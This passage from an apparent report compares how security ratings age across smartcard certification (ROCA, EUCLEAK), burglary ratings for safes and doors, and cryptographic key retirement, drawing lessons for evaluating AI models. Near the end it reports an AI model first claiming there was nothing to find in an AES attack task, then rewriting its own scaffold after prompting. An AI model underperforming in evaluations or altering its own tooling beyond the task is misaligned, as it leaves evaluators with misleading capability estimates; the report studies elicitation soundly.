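Estonia's identity cards used 2048-bit keys. In a random sample of 130,152 citizens, 55 percent had vulnerable keys, as did all 4,414 people sampled from the country's e-residency programme. Breaking each key would cost around $20,000, so an attacker could afford to impersonate a few valuable targets but hardly the whole population.

The researchers announced the flaw in mid-October 2017. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new digital certificates in a nationwide replacement programme. A digital certificate is an electronic record that ties a key to a person, and is separate from the chip's security certificate. Officials had seen no sign of identity theft.

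Other owners had fewer options because Infineon's library often sits in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. They could generate keys elsewhere and load them onto the device, or switch to a key length against which the attack works poorly. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had already released software updates and guidance, according to *Public disclosure*, the CRoCS research group's notice about the flaw.

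### EUCLEAK: a timing leak in the same maker's chips

The second flaw affected ECDSA, another method of signing data. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the long-term key. In Infineon's library, one calculation with this number took a varying amount of time. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) showed that the variation was visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions and enough to recover the key. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device people plug into a computer to log in to websites.

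Roche estimates that the flaw existed for 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, chips with this library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and nearly 30 smaller procedures to maintain existing certificates. Most of the evaluations were at AVA_VAN 5, the top level of vulnerability testing, which requires a product to resist attackers with high attack potential. Evaluations of Infineon's security chips for computers were one level lower.

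To clone a victim's YubiKey for one website, an attacker has to obtain the device, open its case, record the emissions for a few minutes and return it without the victim noticing. The attacker also needs the victim's password if the site requires one. Roche's analysis of the recordings took about 24 hours, and he expects that better software would cut this to under an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper oscilloscope in the €10,000 setup would have been enough. An attacker can reuse the equipment but has to make a new recording for each website's key.

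Working out the attack took much longer. Roche began in early 2022, gave up in the summer of 2023 and started again in early 2024. He could not see or choose the keys inside a YubiKey, so he practised on a programmable smartcard from another company, Feitian, that had a similar Infineon chip. Smartcard evaluators would call this a sibling product. It was cheap and easy to buy, and it had its own EAL 5+ certificate.

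Roche informed the companies and the German and French certifying bodies, BSI and ANSSI, on 19 April 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware on 6 May. Keys sold with older firmware cannot be updated. Infineon reported a working patch on 26 July. As far as Roche knew when he published on 3 September, the patched library had not yet passed Common Criteria certification, so a buyer who insisted on a certified Infineon library would still have got the flawed one.

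A successful attack on a certified chip may matter little to most of its owners. Enginsight's *CVE-2024-45678*, a copy of the public vulnerability record, gives one such flaw a medium severity score of 4.2 out of 10 because the attack is complex and needs physical access. Roche advises people to keep using affected security keys because they protect against phishing (tricking people into logging in to fake websites), and using a device with this flaw is still safer than using none.

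### Why the ratings were wrong

Both products would have failed on the points scale if the evaluators had found the attacks, because a high rating requires 31 points and both attacks score less. ROCA scores roughly 25 against a 2048-bit key. Working out the attack accounts for 13 points, based on more than a month of an expert's time and a few hundred linked computers. Repeating it adds 12, based on under a month of a proficient attacker's time and the same computers. EUCLEAK scores between 18 and 30, depending on how an evaluator counts the interrupted two-year project, the expensive oscilloscope and the practice card.

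Better tools explain little of the gap. The 2013 rules put computers linked over the internet in a higher equipment category, which would have raised ROCA's score by four points to 29, still too low. The mathematical method behind ROCA dates from 1996, and in 2013 another team had used a version of it to break 81 keys from Taiwanese citizens' smartcards. Any laboratory could have generated a large number of keys on an Infineon card and noticed that they were not random, so ROCA was a missed attack.

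EUCLEAK is less clear-cut because knowledge did advance. Roche believes that nobody had previously shown such an attack on this algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described it as safe in a similar use. The evaluators seem to have shared an assumption that was common in their field. But EUCLEAK falls below 31 even when the effort of inventing the attack is counted. The timing variation was already measurable in the first chips, so their rating was too high when they received it, although only an unusually persistent evaluator could have proved it.

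Nemec and colleagues also criticise the scale, because giving points for knowledge of the product rewards developers who keep their designs secret. Neither research team had confidential design information, so an evaluator would have given both attacks zero points for knowledge. Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the flaws, and Infineon sold more flawed chips in the meantime. Nemec and colleagues write that the library came without its source code even for certification, while Roche writes that laboratories do have access to the source.

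The same distinction applies to AI models. If a model's score rises because of agent software that did not exist at launch, the original result is out of date. If testers at launch overlooked a prompt or tool that was already available, the original result was wrong. In that case, scheduled retesting will help only if the new testers try different methods.

### How certificates age

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EU's Common Criteria scheme, the certifying body decides how long each certificate is valid. It can review a certificate before it expires if the holder asks or for another good reason, and may then confirm it, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a different scope or a later expiry date. The holder has to analyse newly discovered vulnerabilities and work with the certifying body on those that affect the certified product.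 In December 2025 the European Commission amended the rules on assurance continuity, which determine how a certificate carries over when the product changes.

Payment terminals follow a simpler rule. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, approves the devices on which customers enter their PINs, and all approvals under the same version of its standard expire on the same day. The council often postpones these dates. A table from the payment technology company NCR Voyix (2025) shows one-year extensions for versions 3, 4 and 5. The council's *Expiry Date Extended for PCI PTS POI v4 Devices* (2022) attributes the version 4 extension to supply-chain disruption.

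Version 5 approvals were due to expire on 30 April 2026 and now run to 30 April 2027. The PCI Security Standards Council extended them because of shortages of technicians and hardware and the difficulty of upgrading complex installations, according to its *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025). It concedes that older devices may resist some emerging attacks less well, but expects no material increase in risk from one more year. The council also moved the expiry of version 6 from April 2031 to April 2032, mainly to give manufacturers time to adapt to version 7 (*Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements*, 2025).

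A payment terminal keeps working after its approval expires. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?* lets each payment brand decide whether merchants may still buy or use the terminal. The terminal maker Verifone (2024) told customers that it could sell expired version 5 devices only to repair or replace similar ones, not for new installations.

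The US standards agency NIST retired a whole standard at once. It runs the FIPS 140 programme with Canada's cybersecurity centre. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* sets out the schedule:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2020 | NIST starts accepting products for evaluation under the new standard, FIPS 140-3 |
| 1 April 2022 | NIST stops accepting products for new FIPS 140-2 certificates |
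| 21 September 2026 | Last day on which a FIPS 140-2 certificate can be active |
| 22 September 2026 | All FIPS 140-2 certificates are on the "historical" list |

Many certificates had lapsed earlier, because each lasted five years at most. NIST lets government agencies keep using products on the historical list, but only in existing systems. Certificates under the new standard also expire. NIST's public register, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), lists one for the Go programming language's cryptographic software that expires on 12 November 2031.

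The 2026 date indicates almost nothing about how hard the old products are to attack. NIST describes few major technical differences between the two standards, and most of the changes concern procedure. Moving a product to the historical list on 22 September did not change how much effort it took to break.

### Expiry, reassessment and withdrawal compared

| | Expiry by date | Reassessment on request | Withdrawal after a break |
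|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar | Usually the developer's request | A demonstrated attack |
| Who bears the cost | Developers pay for new evaluations, and buyers for new devices | The developer pays, and customers wait | Owners and issuers replace devices, and the developer loses sales |
| Devices already in use | Usually stay in service | Stay in service | Stay in service unless somebody can block them |

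The great advantage of expiry by date is that nobody has to discover an attack or ask for a review. It also limits how long buyers rely on an old judgement and gives everyone years to plan. But as the PCI extensions show, it is tempting to postpone the date when it arrives, because the cost of replacing terminals is immediate and visible while the added risk is uncertain.

A new evaluation may also miss a flaw that earlier ones missed. Roche lists five BSI certificates issued between 2012 and 2020 for a single Infineon chip, the M7892 B11. Nemec and colleagues cite one of them, from 2015, which covers a version of the RSA library that they believe was flawed. BSI certified the chip again in 2020, three years after ROCA was disclosed, and the evaluators did not find EUCLEAK.

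Reassessment on request directs laboratories' limited time to products that somebody still wants to sell. But a developer has little reason to request a review that might end its certificate. Reassessment can also delay improvements. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. In April 2025, its developers released a version with algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and the certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. Customers who must use certified cryptography had to wait for the certificate and then for their own suppliers to adopt the certified version. Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, of which only 23 covered the post-quantum algorithms.

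Withdrawing a certificate responds to evidence of a weakness and leaves sound products alone, but it mostly burdens people who bought a certified product in good faith. It also doesn't repair the device. A flaw in a chip's read-only memory stays there for the life of the chip, much as a developer has no control over copies of an AI model that have been downloaded. Estonia could act within weeks because the state controlled the digital certificates on its cards. No one has that control over YubiKeys, so an owner who wants to be rid of the flaw has to buy a new key and register it with each website separately.

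Withdrawals are also hard to time. BSI and ANSSI learned of EUCLEAK in April 2024, three months before Infineon had a working patch. Withdrawing certificates then would have shown attackers where to look, but leaving them in place meant that buyers kept relying on ratings the certifying bodies already had strong reason to doubt.

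## Safes and doors rated in minutes against listed tools

To get a burglary rating, manufacturers of safes, doors and fences submit samples to a test team, which tries to break in with a permitted set of tools. The rating depends on which tools the team used and how long the sample resisted. The attacker's tools are therefore a separate part of the rating, whereas a smartcard's points total combines them with other factors.

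### UL 687: minutes of contact with the tool

UL, an American safety-testing organisation, rates safes under its standard UL 687. The class names combine letters for the type of attack with a number of minutes (UL, 2009).

| Class | Means of attack | Where testers attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | Door and front face | 15 |
| TL-30 | Tools | Door and front face | 30 |
| TRTL-30X6 | Tools and cutting torches | Door and body, on all six sides | 30 |

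The minutes are "net working time". According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. Another retailer, Dean Safe, says that if a drill bit breaks, the clock stops until the testers have replaced it. A real burglar would usually need longer than the rated minutes, because stopping, changing tools and listening for the police all take time.

Two testers attack a TL safe, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. They succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through it, which is smaller than a playing card.

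For the TL-15 and TL-30 classes, UL's testers don't attack the sides or back of the safe. UL instead requires walls at least equivalent to an inch of steel. That requirement specifies a material rather than an amount of effort, so the walls protect less as portable grinders get better at cutting steel. A burglar who can reach the side of a TL-30 safe may need much less than 30 minutes to break in.

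The permitted tools for TL-30 include portable electric tools, carbide drills, abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The locksmith's guide *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained* lists them by type, without voltages. If testers may use whatever models are on sale, the test becomes harder as tools improve, so two safes labelled TL-30 but tested twenty years apart could have faced quite different attacks.

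### EN 1143-1: points for time, noise and equipment

The European standard for safes and strongrooms, EN 1143-1, converts each attack into resistance units (RU). Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which gives this formula:

V = (t × c) + B

Here V is the resistance value, t is the working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and B is the sum of the tools' basic values. One RU is the resistance corresponding to one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0.

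The coefficient reflects the noise, smoke and fumes that might give a burglar away. It is 5 RU a minute for the lightest category of tools, then 7.5, 10 and 15 for heavier ones, and 35 for a category that testers may use only on strongrooms. The basic value is a one-off amount that reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, transport and use, including the skill it takes.

Testers count working time much as under UL 687, except that they count two-handed hammering by the blow, and each blow adds between one and four seconds. They choose the attack they expect to give the lowest total. For a safe, they must measure both partial access, such as a round hole 12.5 centimetres across, and complete access, such as an open door or a hole 35 centimetres across.

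The example below uses the standard's coefficients and basic values, but the times are invented. The testers use a powerful hammer drill, which has a coefficient of 10, and then a long crowbar to finish the larger opening.

| | Partial access | Complete access |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time × coefficient of 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Hammer drill, up to 1,350 watts | 25 | 25 |
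| Carbide-tipped drill bit | 3 | 3 |
| Crowbar, up to 1.5 metres | not used | 7 |
| Resistance value | 88 RU | 135 RU |

Grade III requires at least 80 RU for partial access and 120 for complete access, while grade IV requires 120 and 180. The safe therefore reaches grade III if the testers find no easier attack. Grades for safes run from 0 to X. A Malaysian annex to the standard notes that international banks generally require grade V, which has minimums of 180 and 270 RU.

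Suppose a better drill halves both times but has the same coefficient and basic value. The totals fall to 58 and 85, and the safe drops to grade II. If the new drill were noisy enough for a coefficient of 15, the totals would be 73 and 110, still grade II. Adding 10 points because the drill is hard to obtain and carry would raise them to 83 and 120, and the safe would be back at grade III. The grade thus depends partly on a committee's judgement of how hard a tool is to get and how likely it is to attract attention.

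The testers study the manufacturer's drawings and may try out methods before the timed attack. In smartcard terms, the rating covers exploitation and leaves out most of identification. That makes sense for a safe, because a gang that has worked out how to open one can use the same method on all other safes of the same model.

### LPS 1175: a letter for the tools and a number for the minutes

The British standard LPS 1175 covers doors, shutters, fences, cabinets and similar barriers. Its owner, BRE Global, tests and certifies products through the Loss Prevention Certification Board (LPCB). Since Issue 8 took effect in January 2019, a rating has consisted of a letter from A to H, which identifies the attacker's toolkit, and a delay of 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a lightly corrected version called Issue 8.1, specifies the toolkits in detail.

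| Toolkit | Attackers | Weight of tools per attacker | Some of the strongest tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 kg | Short lever, screwdriver, knife |
| B | 1 | 5 kg | Claw hammer, 3.6-volt drill |
| C | 1 | 10 kg | Crowbar, 12-volt drill, small gas torch |
| D | 1 | 20 kg | Sledgehammer, 12-volt grinder |
| E | 1 | 25 kg | 18-volt grinder, circular saw |
| F | 2 | 25 kg | 36-volt grinder and saws |
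| G | 2 | 25 kg | 54-volt tools, petrol grinder |
| H | 2 | 25 kg | Oxyacetylene cutter, larger petrol saws |

A door rated C5 withstands one attacker with toolkit C for at least five minutes. As in the other schemes, the clock stops for rests and tool changes, but the whole test also has a time limit, which is 20 minutes for a five-minute rating. The attack usually succeeds if the attacker can push an oval block 40 centimetres wide and 22.5 centimetres high, about the size of a person's body, through the opening. For a key safe or display case, testers use a smaller block or an object like those it protects.

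The testers again look for the quickest method and have the manufacturer's drawings. Hilson, a sales director at an access-control company, writes in *Security Perimeters* that about 95 percent of products fail on their first attempt.

Under Issue 7, each product had a single security rating from SR1 to SR8, and a higher rating meant a stronger toolkit and usually a longer delay. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* points out that a buyer who wanted five minutes of delay had to choose SR3, even if toolkit C was stronger than anything the buyer expected. The two-part rating lets buyers choose the toolkit and the delay separately.

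A buyer can also combine barriers. BRE Global suggests that two F5 barriers, one behind the other, are a more realistic way to get ten minutes of delay against toolkit F than a single F10 barrier. Adding the times seems reasonable and perhaps cautious, since rested testers with working tools attack each barrier separately.

### How the standards responded to cordless tools

A cordless grinder can be used at a remote fence, where there is nowhere to plug in a mains-powered one. Hilson says professional-grade cordless cutting tools cost under £200 and describes a burglary in which thieves used a grinder to get through a fence in Eastleigh, in southern England, and stole six small excavators. Avon and Somerset Police link the wider availability of cordless grinders to more attempts to break into construction sites. These reports show that burglars use the tools, but not how often.

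International Security Expo's *LPS 1175 Issue 8* (2021) identifies the development of tools, most recently stronger and more widely available battery-powered ones, as the main reason for the new issue. BRE Global made several changes to the tests:

- A 3.6-volt drill replaced the hand drill in toolkit B.
- Battery and petrol tools replaced mains-powered ones in the stronger toolkits.
- A second attacker joined the tests with toolkits F, G and H.
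- Each attacker's tools now have a weight limit.

The weight limit makes some attacks harder for the testers, so the new tests are not tougher in every respect. Issue 8 also changed the required times. BRE had found that burglars with powerful tools tend to use them to get in faster, but the old scale was based on the assumption that they would also work for longer. Manufacturers could not realistically meet the times for SR6, SR7 and SR8, so those ratings were largely unused. Manufacturers can now certify a barrier for shorter delays against powerful tools, such as F3 or F5, where the old scale offered nothing below the equivalent of F10.

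In the 2012 edition of EN 1143-1, the committee assumed that electric power tools would usually need an external power supply. For the 2019 edition, it kept the existing grades and added an optional test, called T2, that uses new tools from a separate list. A product that passes has "T2" after its grade. The British Standards Institution published this edition as BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019). The German version, DIN's *Secure storage units* (2019), describes the attack tools as "widely updated".

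The same standard already had optional marks for resistance to explosives and to large core drills, and the 2012 edition added one for gas explosions in cash machines. Adding marks keeps old and new grades comparable, but a buyer has to notice when one is missing, because a grade V safe without T2 may never have been tested against the newer tools.

BSI's *NWIP for the Revision of EN 1143-1 Secure storage units*, a proposal for new work, says that attacks with hydraulic tools have become more common but are not yet the main type. It recommends adding test procedures before they become the main type, and the next revision may do so. CEN, the European standards body, published a draft, *Secure storage units* (2026), for comment between August and October 2026.

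Other standards have changed more slowly. EN 1627, a European standard for burglar-resistant doors and windows, still specifies a 14.4-volt drill for one class and mains-powered tools for the two highest, according to Hilson.

### Old ratings and how to recognise them

Products certified to earlier issues of LPS 1175 kept their ratings when Issue 8 appeared. International Security Expo explains that manufacturers do not need to retest them, and that BRE's regular audits check whether products still match their certified performance. These audits can detect a switch to thinner steel, but they do not measure how the original design would fare against a newer grinder.

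BRE Global's conversion table pairs each old rating with a new one, but the paired ratings can involve different tests. SR2 corresponds to B3, but toolkit B had a hand drill under Issue 7 and has a powered drill under Issue 8. SR6 corresponds to F10, but only the F10 test involves two attackers. The old toolkit E is also now toolkit F, so someone who reads that a shutter resisted "toolkit E" needs the issue number to know which tools were used.

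An LPS 1175 rating written as an SR number alone suggests Issue 7 or earlier of the standard, while a letter with a number of minutes suggests Issue 8. According to International Security Expo, UK trade descriptions law requires manufacturers to declare which issue applies. The rating must not be visible from the side an intruder would attack, so a buyer may need to check the certificate or RedBook Live, LPCB's public list of products.

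A safe certified under EN 1143-1 has a metal plate, usually inside the door, that lists the standard, the grade and the year of manufacture. The year suggests which edition of the standard applied, and a T2 mark shows that it was the 2019 edition or later. A UL class name such as TL-30 includes no date, so a buyer has to find out separately when UL tested the design.

### A rating that stays true but may stop being useful

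If a gate held out for ten minutes against a stated set of tools in 2012, that result remains true even after better grinders come out. But the rating may become irrelevant, because today's burglars have different tools.

Naming the toolkit lets the buyer deal with part of this problem. If local burglars switch from crowbars to 18-volt grinders, a buyer can choose a product rated against toolkit E instead of toolkit C without waiting for a new edition of the standard. But this shifts work from the committee to the buyer, who may know little about burglars' tools. Hilson advises buyers to ask whether a barrier will delay an attack with the tools "realistically available today", which they cannot learn from a certificate issued in 2012.

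The toolkits can also go out of date. BRE Global limits tools by properties such as voltage, weight and the size of the cutting disc. Two 18-volt grinders can meet the same limits and still cut at different speeds, so a better motor or disc could shorten an attack that the rating is meant to cover. Correcting this requires new tests and usually a new edition of the standard. ENISA's price bands for smartcard equipment have a similar weakness, since an instrument can improve while its price stays the same.

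EN 1143-1 makes some updates easier because the laboratory records every tool and every period of working time. If a committee decided that the hammer drill in the earlier example had become easy to obtain and cut its basic value from 25 to 11, the laboratory could recalculate the results from its notes. The values would fall from 88 and 135 RU to 74 and 121, and the safe would drop to grade II because it no longer met the 80 RU required for partial access. Testers of AI models could make similar recalculations if they recorded the budget and software used for each result. For a new tool that cuts faster, the laboratory would have to attack another sample of the safe, because nobody has timed that tool on it.

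## Encryption keys rated in operations and retired on a schedule

Unlike safe testers, who list the tools and count the minutes, cryptographers count only the computing steps an attack takes, regardless of who carries it out or on what machine. An encryption method has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, where one operation is roughly the work of trying one key, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

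AES encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key, and no practical attack on it is faster than trying the keys one by one. A 128-bit AES key therefore gives about 128 bits of security. RSA and elliptic-curve methods use a public key and a secret key. An attacker can calculate the secret key from the public one much faster than by guessing, so these methods need longer keys for the same security. Regenscheid (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines*, rates both RSA with 3,072-bit keys and P-256, a common elliptic curve with 256-bit keys, at 128 bits.

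A rating of 128 bits means that the best known attack needs about 2^128 operations. The rating can be too high, as a smartcard's score can, because a faster attack may exist that nobody has published.

### From operations to money

The cost of carrying out a fixed number of operations falls as computers get cheaper. Suppose a key search costs $1 billion today and the price of computing halves every 18 months. In 15 years the price will halve ten times, falling by a factor of 1,024, so the same search will cost about $1 million. After another 15 years, it will cost about $1,000.

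At that rate, an attacker with a fixed budget can search keys one bit longer every 18 months. Designers can allow for this in advance by choosing longer keys. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a 56-bit key, enough to offset 108 years of halvings. Longer keys add little work for users. AES repeats its basic step 14 times with a 256-bit key and 10 times with a 128-bit key, so the longer key takes about 40 percent more work to use and 2^128 times as much work to search.

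### How DES aged

In 1977, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used a 56-bit key and so allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued the same year that this was too few, because a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Nobody is publicly known to have built such a machine at the time.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. Trying every key would have taken about nine days and an average search half that, so the run was slightly lucky.

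Researchers found mathematical shortcuts against DES in the early 1990s, but these required trillions of blocks of text encrypted under the same key. For most attackers, trying every possible key was still easier. DES is therefore a fairly clear example of a rating that went out of date because tools became cheaper.

The decline was less regular than the 18-month rule suggests. In 2006 a German team built a machine called COPACOBANA from about $10,000 worth of parts, and it needed just under nine days for an average search. Measured as price multiplied by time, the cost of a search had fallen by a factor of roughly 12 in eight years, while the rule predicts a factor of 40. Two machines are thin evidence about the trend, but they show how far off a forecast can be even when nothing surprising happens.

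The government reviewed DES every few years and kept renewing it. In 1999, after the public searches for DES keys, NIST restricted it to older systems and recommended Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times. NIST adopted AES in 2001 and withdrew DES in May 2005, nearly seven years after the 1998 machine found a DES key.

### The forecasts of Lenstra and Verheul

Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), turned this history into a method for choosing keys decades ahead. They took 1982 as the last year in which DES gave adequate commercial protection. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Cheaper computing adds two-thirds of a bit a year and bigger budgets add a tenth, so the key length needed in year y for a cipher like AES is:

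56 + (y − 1982) × 23/30

For RSA, they added a third assumption, that better mathematics would also halve the cost of an attack every 18 months. For elliptic curves, they gave two forecasts, one assuming no mathematical progress and one assuming progress at the same rate.

| Year | Cipher such as AES | RSA | Elliptic curve, no mathematical progress | Elliptic curve, steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
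| 2010 | 78 bits | 1,369 bits | 146 bits | 160 bits |
| 2020 | 86 bits | 1,881 bits | 161 bits | 188 bits |
| 2040 | 101 bits | 3,214 bits | 191 bits | 244 bits |

The RSA forecast proved cautious. It rated 1,024-bit keys as adequate only until about 2002, but by 2020 the largest number anyone had factored from the public RSA challenge had 829 bits. Mathematical progress on factoring had been slower than predicted. The forecast gives safe minimum key sizes, so users would want any error to be in this direction, but it also means that some people replaced keys earlier than they had to.

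For ordinary ciphers, the budget assumption looks weak. Bitcoin miners' computers together passed 10^21 hash calculations a second in 2025. If similar machines could test keys at that rate, they would try every 89-bit key, the length the formula gives for 2025, in about a week. Lenstra and Verheul did not foresee that an industry would spend billions of dollars on chips built almost solely to repeat one cryptographic calculation. Few attackers could assemble that much computing power, so whether a key length is "adequate" depends heavily on who is attacking.

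### NIST's end dates

NIST uses similar reasoning to announce years in advance when a given security strength will no longer be acceptable. In 2005, its key-management guidance, SP 800-57, set 2010 as the end date for 80-bit security. A companion document, SP 800-131A, lists which algorithms and key lengths federal agencies may use. It labels a method "deprecated" if users may continue with it but accept some risk, and "disallowed" if they may not use it to protect new data. Many users were not ready when 2010 came, and NIST allowed some 80-bit methods, including 1,024-bit RSA signatures, to continue as deprecated until the end of 2013. The payment-card industry similarly postponed dates for its product approvals.

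The 2020 edition of SP 800-57 accepts 112-bit security, the level 2,048-bit RSA provides, until the end of 2030. According to Encryption Consulting, the 2019 revision of SP 800-131A was still in force in mid-2026, and a draft successor would raise the minimum from 112 to 128 bits.

A separate timetable covers quantum computers. A large enough one could break RSA and elliptic curves, and longer keys would give little protection. Nobody has built such a machine, but the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) warns that adversaries may collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. NIST published three "post-quantum" standards in 2024, which use mathematics that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out NIST's plan for the move, and EconoTimes'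 *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2030 | Specified high-value and high-impact federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves |
| 31 December 2031 | The same federal systems must use post-quantum digital signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves |

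The 2024 draft of this plan still sorted keys by strength. It deprecated only keys with 112-bit security strength after 2030 and allowed stronger ones until 2035 without deprecating them first, as AppViewX's *A Closer Look at NIST's Deadlines to Deprecate Legacy Encryption Algorithms* shows. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the final version deprecates all approved key sizes after 2030. That makes sense if the main worry is a quantum computer, against which a 3,072-bit RSA key is not much safer than a 2,048-bit one.

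Retirement needs long notice because replacement is slow. EconoTimes reports NIST's estimate that the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years to spread through deployed technology. It also reports that government auditors found none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. A ten-year timetable can work if the effort an attack takes falls at a known rate, but it offers much less protection if somebody finds a better attack next month.

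### SIKE and HAWK: years of margin lost at once

SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum method of agreeing on keys, entered the fourth round of NIST's evaluation in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced an attack that recovered a key at the smallest proposed size in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers had intended that size to be about as hard to break as 128-bit AES. Recovering a key at the largest size took less than a day. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997, so part of the necessary knowledge had long been public, as with ROCA, the flaw in Infineon's RSA keys.

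HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum digital signatures, lost strength in July 2026 after two years of expert review. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The model had occasional guidance from one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the kind of mathematics HAWK uses.

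The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest size, HAWK-256, it cut the expected number of operations needed to break a key from 2^64 to 2^38. That is a loss of 26 bits, or a factor of about 67 million. If computing prices halved every 18 months, they would take 39 years to fall by the same factor.

Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its original security, and attacks on its larger sizes are still impractical. But the larger keys would remove much of what made HAWK attractive, and PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published. For SIKE, no reasonable increase in key size would have helped, because the attack's running time grows too slowly with key length.

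Neither scheme was in general use. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) describes both breaks as evidence that public evaluation works. Entrust sells encryption products, so it has a reason to be reassuring, but the point is fair. NIST invites attacks at this stage so that if a design fails, its authors lose some work and hardly anyone else is affected.

### The December 2026 warnings

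Less than five months later, on 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. These systems already faced a deadline on 1 January, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Eight technology companies backed the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

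Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. They also moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

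Outsiders disagree about which algorithms are weaker. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for these curves in their systems, but it still accepts RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as temporary solutions. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory might have contained the same list without any new attack. Hurst's objection is good, and the companies' statement does not resolve the disagreement.

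If Valsorda is right, P-256 has lost part of its strength while RSA-3072 has not, although both have the same 128-bit rating. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves, then in 2015 told those who had not yet moved to save their money for post-quantum methods. An organisation that followed the 2005 advice promptly could now be worse off than one that ignored it. Under even the more pessimistic of Lenstra and Verheul's two forecasts, a 256-bit curve would have remained adequate into the 2040s.

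One way to prepare for a surprise is to use a hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method so that an attacker has to defeat both. Valsorda points out that the NSA now permits a widely available hybrid of this kind, contrary to its earlier recommendations. NIST (2026) asked organisations to speed up their planned transitions and said that it and other cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do.

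Faster replacement protects future messages. It does nothing for messages that an adversary has already recorded, because their owner cannot encrypt those copies again.

### Cheaper computing and new techniques in elicitation

Elicitation of AI models also improves both steadily and suddenly. As computing gets cheaper, models can be given a larger token budget, which is the cap on how much text they may process and produce in one attempt. The effects of new techniques are harder to predict.

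A developer can plan for falling prices much as Lenstra and Verheul did. Suppose the machine work needed for a harm costs 100 times as much as the threshold allows. If prices halve every 18 months, that margin lasts about ten years. If they fall thirteenfold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for reaching a fixed benchmark score, it lasts less than 22 months. That rate overstates how fast prices fall for a single unchanged model. The calculation also leaves out the attacker's own labour, which may get cheaper at a different rate or not at all.

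A new technique can use up the same margin in a day. Anthropic's work on AES gives an unusually detailed example. Anthropic used one model throughout, Claude Mythos Preview, and asked it to improve on published attacks against weakened versions of the cipher. In its first runs, the model reported that there was nothing to find. A researcher then told it in a short message that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model rewrote its own scaffold and began to produce new ideas. After several more days and a few more messages, it had an attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The full cipher is unaffected, and even the improved attack is far from practical.

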